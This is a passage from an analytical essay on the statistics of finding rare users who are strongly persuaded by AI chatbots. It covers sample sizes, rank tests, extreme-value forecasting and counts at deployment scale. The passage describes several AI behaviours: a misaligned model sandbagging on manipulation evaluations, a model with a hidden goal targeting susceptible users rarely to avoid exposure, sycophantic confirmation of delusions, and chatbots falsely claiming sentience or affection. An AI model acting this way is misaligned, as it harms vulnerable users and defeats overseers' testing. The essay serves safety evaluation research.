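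The same study also shows how much the setting can matter. On a scale that ran from one candidate to the other, people who had talked with chatbots supporting opposite candidates ended up 2.9 points apart in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. In another experiment, about a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic substances, the conversations moved strong opponents 14.8 points towards support but strong supporters only 5.6 points towards opposition. Strong opponents may be easier to move, or the case for legalisation may have been easier to argue. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the two groups heard different arguments.

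Research on social media gives another reason to expect differences between people. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a theory that the effects of media depend on personal characteristics, stage of development and social circumstances. It cites a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others and hardly any change for the rest. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these associations do not show that social media caused the changes. Well-being is also quite different from agreement with an argument. The study is relevant mainly because the average association was near zero even though it was positive for some adolescents and negative for others.

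### A rare trait inside every group

The comparisons by age, party or education do not test for rare strong responders, because each compares one group average with another. Suppose almost everyone moves 5 points after a conversation, but a few people with some unmeasured trait move 60. If one in a thousand people in each party has the trait, both parties show an average effect of 5.055 points. If the trait is three times as common among Republicans, their average rises to 5.165. That difference of about a tenth of a point would go unnoticed next to the ordinary differences that Coppock reports.

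In a draft chapter on how people process information, Coppock (2019) warns that when an effect differs between parties, party may only be a marker for unobserved causes. Unobserved causes need not correlate with party or anything else a questionnaire measures. They could also be temporary, such as a bereavement or a week without sleep, in which case even a complete list of a person's stable traits would miss them.

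Experiments on volunteers recruited for convenience tend to find the same average effects as experiments on nationally representative samples. Either effects vary little between people, or they vary a lot for reasons unrelated to who volunteers. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) compared subgroups in 27 pairs of original and repeated studies, with 101,745 responses in all, and found mostly uniform effects. That favours the first explanation for the traits they could compare. If effects varied with a trait that is rare, unmeasured and equally common in both kinds of sample, the data would look the same.

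Coppock's theory of why effects are similar also indicates what an exception would look like. He explains persuasion by Bayesian reasoning, in which a person updates a prior belief according to how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose two people each give a claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and a chatbot offers evidence for it. The first person considers the evidence twice as likely if the claim is true, so her odds become 2 to 9 and her belief rises to 18%. The second trusts the chatbot so much that she considers the evidence 90 times as likely if the claim is true, so her odds become 10 to 1 and her belief rises to 91%.

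Both people follow the same rule and differ only in how reliable they think the source is. Sides reports that Coppock finds the Bayesian picture useful because he thinks people do not differ much in how they weigh evidence. The experiments support this for the averages of large groups, but they cannot show that it holds for one person in a hundred thousand. The Canadian link between trust in AI and larger effects is at least consistent with the second person's behaviour.

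### Whether anything requires a heavy tail

A developer could fairly reply that these data contain no evidence of a heavy tail. Most measured shifts are small, and a modest spread around the average would account for them. Coppock also argues that if persuasive effects were much bigger, people would keep changing their minds with every new advertisement. Opinion scales limit how far anyone can move, too. On a 100-point scale, someone who starts at 70 can move up only 30 points.

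The upper limit of a response scale can create apparent differences in susceptibility. In the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues compared supporters of Kamala Harris who had talked with a pro-Harris chatbot with those who had talked with a pro-Trump one. Among supporters not yet certain to vote, the pro-Harris conversations raised the stated likelihood of voting by 5.2 points more than the pro-Trump ones. Among those who had already put their likelihood at 100%, the difference was 0.5 points. The second group had no room to go up, so a tenfold gap of this kind probably reflects the limit of the scale rather than the presence of rare strong responders.

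Because of the boundary, the developer also can't see some differences between participants. One who is mildly convinced and another who is ready to hand over her savings may both end a conversation at 100. Experiments that measure behaviour with small sums have the same problem. When people gave an average of 21.3 pence more to Save the Children after talking with an AI, about 21 in every hundred may each have given an extra pound, or almost everyone may have given a little more. Nobody could give more than the £1 on offer, so a participant persuaded to give away thousands would still have been recorded as giving £1.

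The conversations and advertisements in these experiments were also short. In the panel discussion of Coppock's book, the political scientist James Druckman asked how uniform the effects would be if the important differences were in context and dose rather than between people. Some users confide in a chat assistant every evening for months. The effect of a single article or a brief conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot is weak evidence of how much an assistant could influence those users, or how much their responses would differ.

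## Why experiments miss rare strong responders

A larger experiment would make it easier to find out whether a few people respond very strongly to a chatbot, but it would not remove every difficulty. Even with more participants, researchers cannot observe the same person both with and without the conversation, and they are not allowed to expose vulnerable people to serious losses.

### What it means to find nobody

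Suppose researchers watch 100 people talk with a chatbot, and none does anything drastic. The true rate of drastic responses may still be above zero. If it were 3%, the chance that 100 random people would include no drastic responders is 0.97^100, or about 5%. Higher rates would make this result even less likely, so the researchers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3%.

If a share *p* of the population would respond, the chance that a sample of *n* people includes no responders is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so finding no responders puts a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the rate, a result known as the "rule of three". Finding one responder raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*. To rule out a rate of one in a million, researchers would need about three million participants with no responders among them.

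In the 10,101-person study by Akbulut and colleagues, the published counts add up to 6,812 participants who talked with Gemini 3 Pro, while the rest read cards. If none of the 6,812 had responded dramatically, the upper limit on the rate of such responses would be about 1 in 2,270. This assumes that every conversation was an equivalent test. Only 3,396 participants talked with a chatbot instructed to use manipulative techniques, so the limit for that version would be about 1 in 1,130. Only 1,144 of them discussed finance, where the chatbot was most effective, and the limit there would be about 1 in 380.

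The rule also assumes that researchers can recognise a case. In the finance experiments, 153 of the 435 card readers who started out favouring the other fund crossed the midpoint of the scale without talking to a chatbot. So some participants who crossed after a conversation would have crossed anyway, and researchers cannot tell which ones. A count of zero is easy to interpret only for an act that people almost never commit unprompted, such as sending their savings to a stranger. None of the persuasion experiments described so far gave participants the opportunity to commit such an act.

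### How a few people disappear in an average

Most persuasion studies compare averages, which dilute rare responses. If 0.1% of people move 80 points on a 100-point scale after a conversation and nobody else moves, the average moves by 0.08 points. Opinions on most subjects vary far more than that from person to person, which makes such a small difference hard to detect.

An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, needs 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)² people in each group by the standard formula. The 7.85 comes from the 80% and 5% figures. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 0.08 points, that is about 1.5 million people per group. If responders are ten times rarer, the difference is ten times smaller. Because the formula squares the difference, the experiment then needs a hundred times as many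 people, or about 150 million per group.

The formula also shows what a realistic experiment can detect. With 1,200 people in each group, about the size of the public-policy groups in the Gemini study, the smallest average difference that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is 2.9 points. To produce that difference, people who move 80 points would have to make up about 3.6% of the population.

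Researchers can reduce the required sample by also asking for opinions before the conversation. If the first answer has a correlation of 0.8 with the second, adjusting for it removes 64% of the variance, and the requirement falls from 1.5 million to about 550,000 people per group. Even then, researchers could not tell from the average whether a few people or everybody had changed their opinions.

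### The 99% pass mark

Dassanayake and colleagues suggested a standard of 99% confidence that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each manipulation task. If the true success rate were exactly 0.1%, there would be a 1% chance that 4,603 attempts all failed. A developer therefore needs about 4,600 attempts without a success, or about 6,600 if one attempt succeeds. Testing ten tasks would take at least 46,000 attempts, and Dassanayake and colleagues point out that a realistic test of manipulation needs human participants.

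This standard would be hard for a developer to meet. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a tenth of the limit, would still record at least one success in 37% of such tests. For a public chatbot, however, the standard would be far too weak, because 0.1% of 1.2 billion users is 1.2 million people. Dassanayake and colleagues offered the figure as an example for internal deployment, where the model talks with a company's employees, not public release.

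The test also depends on how many different people take part. A developer could collect 4,600 attempts by having 46 volunteers talk with the model 100 times each. If every attempt failed, the developer would know a lot about those 46 people, but at 99% confidence nearly 10% of the population could still be susceptible. Dassanayake and colleagues ask for a wide range of human targets, which would rule out this design.

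A failed attempt is also informative only if the model tried. A misaligned model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose (sandbagging), and Dassanayake and colleagues note that misleading evaluators like this is itself a form of manipulation. They suggest testing for it by varying the signs that someone is watching, or by adding random noise to the model's parameters. Noise should gradually worsen the results of a model that lacks the ability, but may at first improve those of a model that is holding back. They caution that these methods cannot yet fully rule out sandbagging.

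### What two groups cannot show

Another difficulty would remain even with a billion participants. Random assignment shows how outcomes are spread in each group, but not how any member of one group would have behaved in the other.

In the finance experiments, 62% of participants invested some of their extra bonus after explicit steering, compared with 52% of those who read cards. Even if these percentages had no error due to chance, the share of people who invested because of the chatbot could be anywhere from 10% to 48%. It would be 10% if everyone who would have invested after reading cards also did so after the conversation. It would be 48% if the chatbot won over everyone who would not have invested after reading cards, but then it must also have deterred another 38% of participants who otherwise would have.

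The second possibility is far-fetched. If a researcher assumes that the chatbot put nobody off, the answer is exactly 10%, but that assumption is a judgement the data cannot confirm. Statisticians have worked out how far data alone can narrow such a range. Fan and Park (2010), in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, developed ways to estimate these limits for experiments with two groups and to allow for sampling error. Bounds are "sharp" when the data cannot justify any narrower ones without further assumptions.

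Sharp bounds can still be very wide. Suppose opinion scores after the experiment are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. The same data would arise if the conversation affected nobody, or if the fifth of people with the lowest scores each moved up 80 points and everyone else moved down 20. The bounds on the share who moved up 80 points therefore run from zero to 20%. Nobody expects a chatbot to produce the second pattern, but a developer who wants to show that the share is below 0.1% would have to rely on psychology or earlier measurements to exclude it.

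### Signs that people respond differently

Researchers can still look for signs of uneven effects in the data. Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, start from the case in which a treatment changes everyone's outcome by the same amount. The treated group's outcomes then have the same distribution as the comparison group's, shifted up or down, so both groups have the same variance. If the variances differ by more than chance allows, the effect must vary between people.

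Equal variances do not prove that the effect was the same for everyone. In the invented example above, the two groups have identical variances although a fifth of the people moved 80 points. Ding and colleagues find it hard to imagine a practical case in which effects vary substantially and the two groups' distributions still have the same shape. That is reasonable when effects vary across much of a population, but rare responders barely change the shape. If 0.1% of people move 80 points, the standard deviation rises from 25 to about 25.1. Detecting that change would take about 300,000 people per group if opinions followed a bell curve, and the standard test for comparing variances is unreliable if they don't.

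Ding and colleagues' own test compares the two groups' whole outcome distributions. It shifts one group's outcomes by the average effect, which would make the distributions match if everyone had responded equally, and measures the largest remaining gap. Because the average effect is uncertain, they repeat the calculation for every plausible value and keep the result that gives the weakest evidence of variation. When they applied the test to Head Start, an American preschool programme, they found substantial variation in the effect that the children's age, bilingual background and earlier academic skills did not explain.

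Such a result would be a useful warning about a chatbot, but Ding and colleagues stress that the test doesn't show where the variation comes from. A few people may have moved a long way, or many people may have moved by slightly different amounts. A negative result would be only weak evidence against rare strong responders, because responders who make up 0.1% of the population can open a gap of at most 0.1 percentage points between the two distributions.

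*Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) splits the variation in treatment effects into a part that recorded traits explain and an unexplained remainder. A large explained part would help a developer identify which users need protection. A rare trait that no questionnaire records would be in the remainder, along with everything else the researchers did not measure.

### Tests built for a small minority

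Some medical treatments and toxic substances affect only a few people strongly. An ordinary rank test orders all participants by outcome and adds up the ranks of those who received the treatment, so a few dramatic responses hardly change the total. *Confidence Intervals for Uncommon but Dramatic Responses to Treatment* (2007) discusses tests that give low responses almost equal scores and higher responses steeply rising ones. These tests are much more powerful when only a small fraction of people respond dramatically. The paper applies them to the birth weights of smokers' babies and to DNA damage in aluminium workers.

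A common version, the Stephenson test, counts how often a person would have the highest outcome in a small group. With groups of five drawn from ten people, the person with the highest outcome ranks first in 126 possible groups, the next person in 70, and the person fifth from the bottom in one. The result therefore depends mostly on who has the highest outcomes.

The advantage is easiest to see with an act that nobody commits unprompted. Suppose half the participants talk with a chatbot, half do not, and the only five people who later send their savings to a stranger all talked with it. If the chatbot had no effect, each of the five would be equally likely to come from either group, so the chance of this result would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. Five people can therefore provide evidence of an effect even if the average barely changes.

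The table compares how many participants each group needs for about an 80% chance of detecting people who move 80 points, assuming opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points.

| What the researchers compare | If 1 person in 1,000 responds | If 1 person in 10,000 responds |
|---|---|---|
| Average opinion | 1.5 million | 150 million |
| Average opinion, adjusted for earlier answers | 550,000 | 55 million |
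| Variance of opinion | 300,000 | 30 million |
| Number of 80-point moves, if 1% of the comparison group also moves that far | 160,000 | 16 million |
| Number of 80-point moves, if nobody in the comparison group does | 6,700 | 67,000 |

A clean outcome reduces the number of participants needed more than 200-fold when 1 in 1,000 people are responders, and more than 2,000-fold when 1 in 10,000 are. An experiment with 6,700 people per group is expensive but possible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited nearly 77,000 participants for their studies of political opinion. But opinion ratings are not a clean outcome, because people misread questions, answer carelessly and change their minds for other reasons.

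### Lower limits and upper limits

Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021), in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, showed how tests of this kind can also estimate the size of the largest individual effects. They reanalysed a study of chromosome damage in people exposed to benzene, an industrial chemical. They matched 20 exposed people with 20 similar unexposed people and treated exposure as if it had been random. With 90% confidence, the largest effect in the sample was an increase of at least 14.2 percentage points in the share of damaged cells. At least 15 of the 40 people would suffer some damage from exposure, and at least nine would have an increase of at least 5 points.

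A similar analysis of a chatbot experiment could show that strong responders exist even if the average effect were small, without assuming bell curves or heavy tails. But it would give only a lower limit on the largest effect, as in the benzene results, where the interval starts at 14.2 and has no upper end. A safety case needs an upper limit, and reversing the test does not supply one for the most affected person. Almost any data are compatible with one participant having responded enormously, since that participant might have given a very low answer without the conversation.

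The choice of test can also change how many people an experiment appears to have helped. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment on teacher training. One rank test could suggest that only a small minority of teachers had benefited, whereas the paper's combined test indicated that roughly half had. Both results are lower limits, so they are compatible, but a reader who saw only the weaker one could easily mistake it for an estimate of the true share.

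Choosing the most favourable test after seeing the data makes a false alarm more likely, because each test a researcher tries is another chance for one. Kim and colleagues combine several tests and correct for having tried more than one. Developers who publish analyses of rare responders should use such a method or name their test in advance. Even then, a failure to detect strong responders would not show that there are none, and it would be weak evidence if the test had little power to find them.

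### Participants, sessions and stakes

These calculations assume that participants resemble the users the developer wants to protect. Akbulut and colleagues recruited participants through online platforms for paid work. These workers had to follow instructions, hold a written conversation and, in the finance experiments, pass a comprehension quiz. People with dementia or in an acute mental crisis are probably rarer among them than among the public. If susceptible people are ten times rarer among participants than among users, a limit of 1 in 2,270 for participants becomes 1 in 227 for users. If such people never take part, adding more participants will not reveal them.

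The scoring can also hide strong responses. Akbulut and colleagues counted a move from 48 to 52 as a flip, just like a move from 2 to 98. They counted a move from 90 to 95 as strengthening a view, but not a move from 50 to 74. These rules are workable for comparing groups, but the published counts do not show how far anyone moved. The individual records would be more informative, and Akbulut and colleagues say they aim to release their data.

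The sessions were too brief to show an effect that needs weeks of growing trust. On the other hand, participants had to stay in the browser window, partly so they would not discover that the charities were invented. A user at home can look things up or ask a relative, so the experiment may have exaggerated the chatbot's influence on some people.

The stakes also limited what participants could do in these experiments, as the £1 limit did in the charity experiment. American participants in the public-policy experiments could give away at most a $3 bonus, and participants in the health experiments could at most exchange their whole bonus for a seven-day trial of a supplement.

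Higher stakes would make the outcome more informative but would be unethical. A Google DeepMind review committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work of Akbulut and colleagues, and every participant received an explanation of the deception at the end. These protections are right, but they rule out the outcomes that would make strong responders easiest to recognise.

Ethics also limits how manipulative a chatbot can be in experiments with people. Akbulut and colleagues ran additional conversations in which another AI model played the participant, partly because they could then instruct the chatbot to behave more adversarially than was acceptable with people. Manipulative techniques appeared in 64.5% of its replies under explicit steering, compared with 30.3% with human participants. They attribute the difference mainly to how the simulated participants behaved. Whatever the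 cause, the results with people do not cover the chatbot's most aggressive behavior, and simulated participants cannot show whether a real person would have given in.

Researchers can sometimes replace a harmful act with a harmless imitation. Dassanayake and colleagues describe an earlier test in which a model with a hidden purpose tried to get participants to click a suspicious link or run a piece of code. Researchers can make the link safe, and few people would run unfamiliar code without being asked, so the test gives a cleaner outcome than an opinion rating. But participants may reasonably trust a study not to damage their computers, and the test doesn't show who would do something much worse. Monitoring after release could include the vulnerable people whom experiments leave out, but only once the model is talking with them.

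### Testing the same people many times

Another way to find susceptible people is to test each participant repeatedly. In a repeated-measures design, one person might discuss ten topics with a persuasive chatbot and ten with a neutral one, in random order. The difference between her average answers after the two kinds of discussion estimates how strongly she responds in general. It doesn't show how much the persuasive chatbot changed her answer on any single topic, because she discusses each topic with only one of the chatbots.

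Testing each person on several topics makes it easier to distinguish strong responders from noise. If a person's answers vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 25 points, comparing one topic in each condition gives a standard error of 35 points, which is too large to judge a single person. With ten topics in each condition, the standard error falls to 11 points. Among 10,000 people who do not respond at all, the largest difference due to chance would then be about 43 points, so someone who regularly moves 60 points would stand out.

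Such a study would need 200,000 conversations, but the rule of three would still apply to the number of people, so if nobody among the 10,000 stood out, a rate of 1 in 3,300 would remain possible. The design also assumes that one conversation doesn't affect the next, but participants might grow suspicious after a few attempts or come to trust the chatbot. People who complete twenty sessions are probably more patient than most.

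The design's greatest weakness is that it assumes susceptibility is a stable and general trait. A man might resist arguments about taxes and trains but believe anything that promises a cure for his daughter's illness, so his average across twenty topics would look ordinary. The design would also miss temporary causes of susceptibility, such as a bereavement.

### Extrapolating from the most extreme cases

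A model may refuse every dangerous request in a test of 1,000 and still comply with one of the billions it receives after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses this problem with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets larger. Engineers and insurers similarly extrapolate from the largest floods on record to prepare for larger ones.

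Jones and colleagues first replace each request's yes-or-no result with a probability, since a request that seems to fail may succeed once in 500 attempts. They put the same request to the model many times, or calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular answer. They then take the ten requests with the highest probabilities and convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). For many distributions, the highest scores rise by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, and Jones and colleagues extend this straight line to larger numbers of requests.

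Suppose the riskiest request in a hundred succeeds 0.1% of the time and the riskiest in a thousand succeeds 1% of the time. On the straight-line assumption, the riskiest in 10,000 would succeed about 5% of the time and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%. The developer can make this forecast without having seen a request that usually works.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts by generating up to 100,000 requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from another method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

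The gap was much larger when Jones and colleagues forecast how many requests would exceed a set level of risk. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 6 or 7 with the extreme-value method and by a factor of between 2,000 and 11,000 with the bell curve. These results concern requests to a model rather than people, but they show how badly a curve that fits typical cases can fail for rare ones. Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk could be high even when no single request was likely to succeed, because many small chances add up. The same could hold for persuasion, since a model with enough mildly susceptible users would probably persuade at least one of them.

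A developer could use the method directly to forecast how often a model will attempt manipulation, because that is the model's own behaviour. Forecasting how people respond is much harder. Researchers can send a model the same request 500 times with no memory of earlier attempts, but a person would remember them. Researchers would therefore have to estimate each participant's susceptibility from a limited number of different conversations. If the estimates were noisy, the ten highest would mostly belong to people who had been lucky, careless or distracted.

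The forecast would also have to extrapolate further than the method has been tested. Jones and colleagues tested it over at most a thousandfold increase, but going from 10,000 participants to the 700 million weekly users of ChatGPT is a 70,000-fold increase. They expect the method to work over larger increases but have not checked, because generating the data for comparison would be too expensive. They also assumed that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and warn that malicious users may change their approach in response to the model. With persuasion, the model can also adapt to the person, so its success in a short scripted study may be a poor guide to what it could achieve by trying different approaches for months.

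Finally, the method assumes that the most extreme cases in the sample follow the same pattern as the still more extreme cases outside it. This might hold if susceptibility came from many ordinary traits, such as loneliness, trust and tiredness, each adding a little. It would fail if the strongest responses had a separate cause, such as a rare psychiatric condition. A random sample of 10,000 people has about a 90% chance of including no one with a condition that affects one person in 100,000, and the sample's ten most responsive participants would then give no information about that condition.

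## From a rate to a number of people

A trait too rare to turn up among 10,000 study participants may still occur in thousands of a popular chatbot's users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. According to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the same figure for ChatGPT alone. A trait found in one in 100,000 of those users would be present in 12,000 people.

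If *n* people each face an attempt at influence, and each has a chance *p* of responding, the expected number of responders is *n* × *p*. The chance of at least one responder is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, because (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance that nobody responds. The table shows what a rate of one in 100,000 means for groups of different sizes.

| People who face an attempt | Expected responders | Chance of at least one |
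|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1.2 billion | 12,000 | practically 100% |

The same model would probably influence nobody in a company of 1,000 people but would almost certainly influence somebody in a large city. Beyond about 300,000 people, a larger audience increases the number of people influenced but hardly changes the chance of influencing at least one.

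If 1.2 billion people face an attempt, the rate would have to be below one in 120 billion to keep the chance of even one responder below 1%. No experiment could demonstrate a rate that low, because 120 billion is about fifteen times the number of people alive. The study by Akbulut and colleagues could at best have supported a limit of 1 in 2,270, which would allow about 530,000 responders among 1.2 billion people. A developer therefore has to argue that far fewer people would face an attempt, or that a few successes would do limited damage.

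### What OpenAI found among its users

Developers have data on rare events that no experiment could provide, because they can search all their users' conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentage of users who show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these percentages into numbers of people, using the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. The last column below applies the same percentages to 1.2 billion weekly users.

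| Sign in the conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People among 800 million | People among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warned that all the estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed, so the last column is a rough projection.

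False alarms are a bigger problem. OpenAI compares its search to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. For such a disease, even a test that is right 99% of the time would flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users and missed no real cases, the true share with signs of psychosis or mania would be about 0.02%, and the estimate would fall from 560,000 people to 160,000. Missed cases would raise the estimate. OpenAI did not publish the error rates needed to correct for either kind of error.

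Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had caused anything. OpenAI points out that such symptoms occur in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are ill. To find how many people the chatbot made worse, researchers would have to know how many of the same people would have shown the signs without it. The chatbot may also have helped some of them. OpenAI's percentages do not estimate the rate *p* in the formula, which is the chance that a person responds to an attempt at influence. They do show that a very large deployment includes many people in states that a short experiment with paid volunteers would rarely include.

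### Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring a chatbot's effects on its users. They studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could disempower someone by distorting their picture of reality, replacing their moral judgement with the model's, or leading them to act against their own values. They mainly rated the potential for each of these effects, since they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values or does afterwards.

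A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for harm in the rest from "none" to "severe". The potential for reality distortion was severe if, for instance, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. Where the potential was at least moderate, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

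Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted moral judgement and for actions against the user's own values was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted view of reality appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. No actual cases of distorted moral judgement were detected.

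Sharma and colleagues then applied their rates to an assumed 100 million conversations a day. They estimated that about 76,000 would have severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. The same calculation gives 48,000 conversations a day with signs that the user had already adopted a distorted belief.

These figures are less precise than they look. When the researchers compared Opus's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level of each other. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, and the figures for severe cases depend on that distinction. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual harm are probably too low, since many people never return to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong. They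 also caution that the rates describe Claude and its users, and may be quite different for other assistants.

In some cases, people came to believe in elaborate conspiracies, then confronted the supposed conspirators, ended relationships or filed documents. Most said they still believed and expressed no regret. But the data do not show what these people believed before the chat, so some may have done the same without Claude.

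The data also don't show that Claude steered anyone towards a goal of its own. Distortion came mostly from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user, and rarely from invented facts. People usually brought a suspicion, asked Claude to confirm it and built on the answer. A misaligned model trying to cause a catastrophe would face a harder task, because it would need a person to take a specific action that few users are already inclined to take. Still, the cases are evidence that chatbot conversations can accompany drastic action, which gives premise 1 some support but doesn't establish a rate.

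### Reports without a denominator

Other research starts from reports of harm. The fullest example, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), analysed 185 accounts, 95 from users themselves and 90 from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Raters found delusions in 102 accounts, and four accounts mentioned a death by suicide. These numbers cannot be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many users had similar experiences and did not report them, or how many people the call for accounts reached. Raters found that the chatbot had endorsed the belief in only 50 of the 102 accounts with delusions, so the chatbot's part is often unclear even in a collection of suspected harms.

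*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of transcripts from people who reported psychological harm, has a similar problem because it lacks a comparison group. Every participant had talked with a chatbot that misrepresented its sentience or abilities and claimed romantic feelings or close friendship. This behavior might be a cause of the harm, or it might also be common in long conversations with people who weren't harmed. Collections like these can show what extreme cases look like, but a safety case requires an estimate of how many there are.

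### Many copies, one disposition

Unlike a billion human advisers, a chatbot with a billion users runs most of its conversations on copies of a few models, and the copies of a model have identical weights. In Sharma and colleagues' sample, about 60% of conversations ran on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The copies don't behave identically, because they respond to different users and their replies are partly random. But if the model tends to flatter anxious people, every copy has that tendency.

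Errors add up differently across copies of one model than across separate people. If a firm hires 10,000 human advisers, each with an independent 1% chance of being dishonest, about 100 will be dishonest, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. If it instead uses 10,000 copies of one model that has a 1% chance of a hidden harmful goal, there is a 99% chance that no copy has the goal and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do. The average is 100 in both cases, but the firm can plan for a fairly predictable number only with the human advisers.

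The copies are safer in one way, since most of the time nothing is wrong with any of them. But an inability argument has to cover the bad case, in which every user is talking to a copy that has the goal. A mistake about the model's ability would also apply to every copy. If tests made the model seem a tenth as persuasive as it is, the error would not average out over more users.

Because copies of a model share weights, they can also search across users without any communication between conversations. A model could be disposed to try a certain approach whenever a user seems to trust it completely. Each copy would need information only about its own user, yet together the copies would cover the whole user base. Mail fraud works in a similar way when the same letter goes to a million addresses.

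Such a search is limited because copies that do not communicate cannot learn from one another's failures. They also cannot easily arrange for two people to act together, such as the two signatories of a bank transfer, so the search works best for harms that one person can cause alone. It also exposes the model, because a developer who discovers the disposition in one conversation has reason to suspect it in all of them.

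A developer can also correct a shared fault for everyone at once. On a deliberately difficult test of mental health conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 27% of its responses, and its October replacement did so in 92%. OpenAI estimated that the update cut unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65% in actual use. Until then, users across the service had been talking with a model that had the same weakness. Their ratings may not reveal such a weakness quickly, since Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than usual.

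### How many people would face an attempt

The formula uses the number of people who face an attempt at influence, which can be far below the number of users. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) makes this point using the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. People must receive a message before they can accept it, but most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because they pay participants to have the conversation.

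In two survey experiments with about 10,000 participants, a chatbot was roughly as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. To find an audience outside a survey, Chen and colleagues then ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to chat with the bot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages, or fewer than one in a hundred. They calculated that if the same advertisement reached 130 million American adults, it would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and, assuming a 5-point effect, about 57,000 votes. Applying the 5-point effect to all 130 million adults would have given 6.5 million votes.

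Chen and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. The $100 figure assumes that an advertisement is only 1% as effective in real life as in a survey, the lowest of twelve expert guesses. With the median guess of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper, but getting strangers to talk with one is difficult either way.

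A chat assistant has already overcome part of that difficulty because its users come to it, though mostly for something else. About 40% of the conversations Sharma and colleagues analysed concerned software development, where a sudden appeal to move money would look bizarre. A misaligned model would also have reasons to attempt influence rarely, since each failure might reveal its misalignment.

If the model made an attempt with one user in 10,000, then 120,000 of 1.2 billion users would face one. At a response rate of one in 100,000, the expected number of responders would be 1.2, compared with 12,000 if every user faced an attempt, and the chance of at least one would be about 70%. This assumes that the model chooses its targets at random. If it could recognise susceptible people, the number of attempts would fall while the response rate rose, and the number of responders might hardly change.

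### Conversations, people and harm

Using the formula with deployment figures also requires knowing what the rate counts. Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately and could not follow users across conversations. The 0.048% of conversations with signs of a distorted belief might come from a few people who return daily or from many people who had one bad conversation each. If every user had 100 conversations a year, the share of users affected that year could be anywhere from 0.048%, if every conversation of an affected user showed such signs, to 4.8%, if no user was affected twice.

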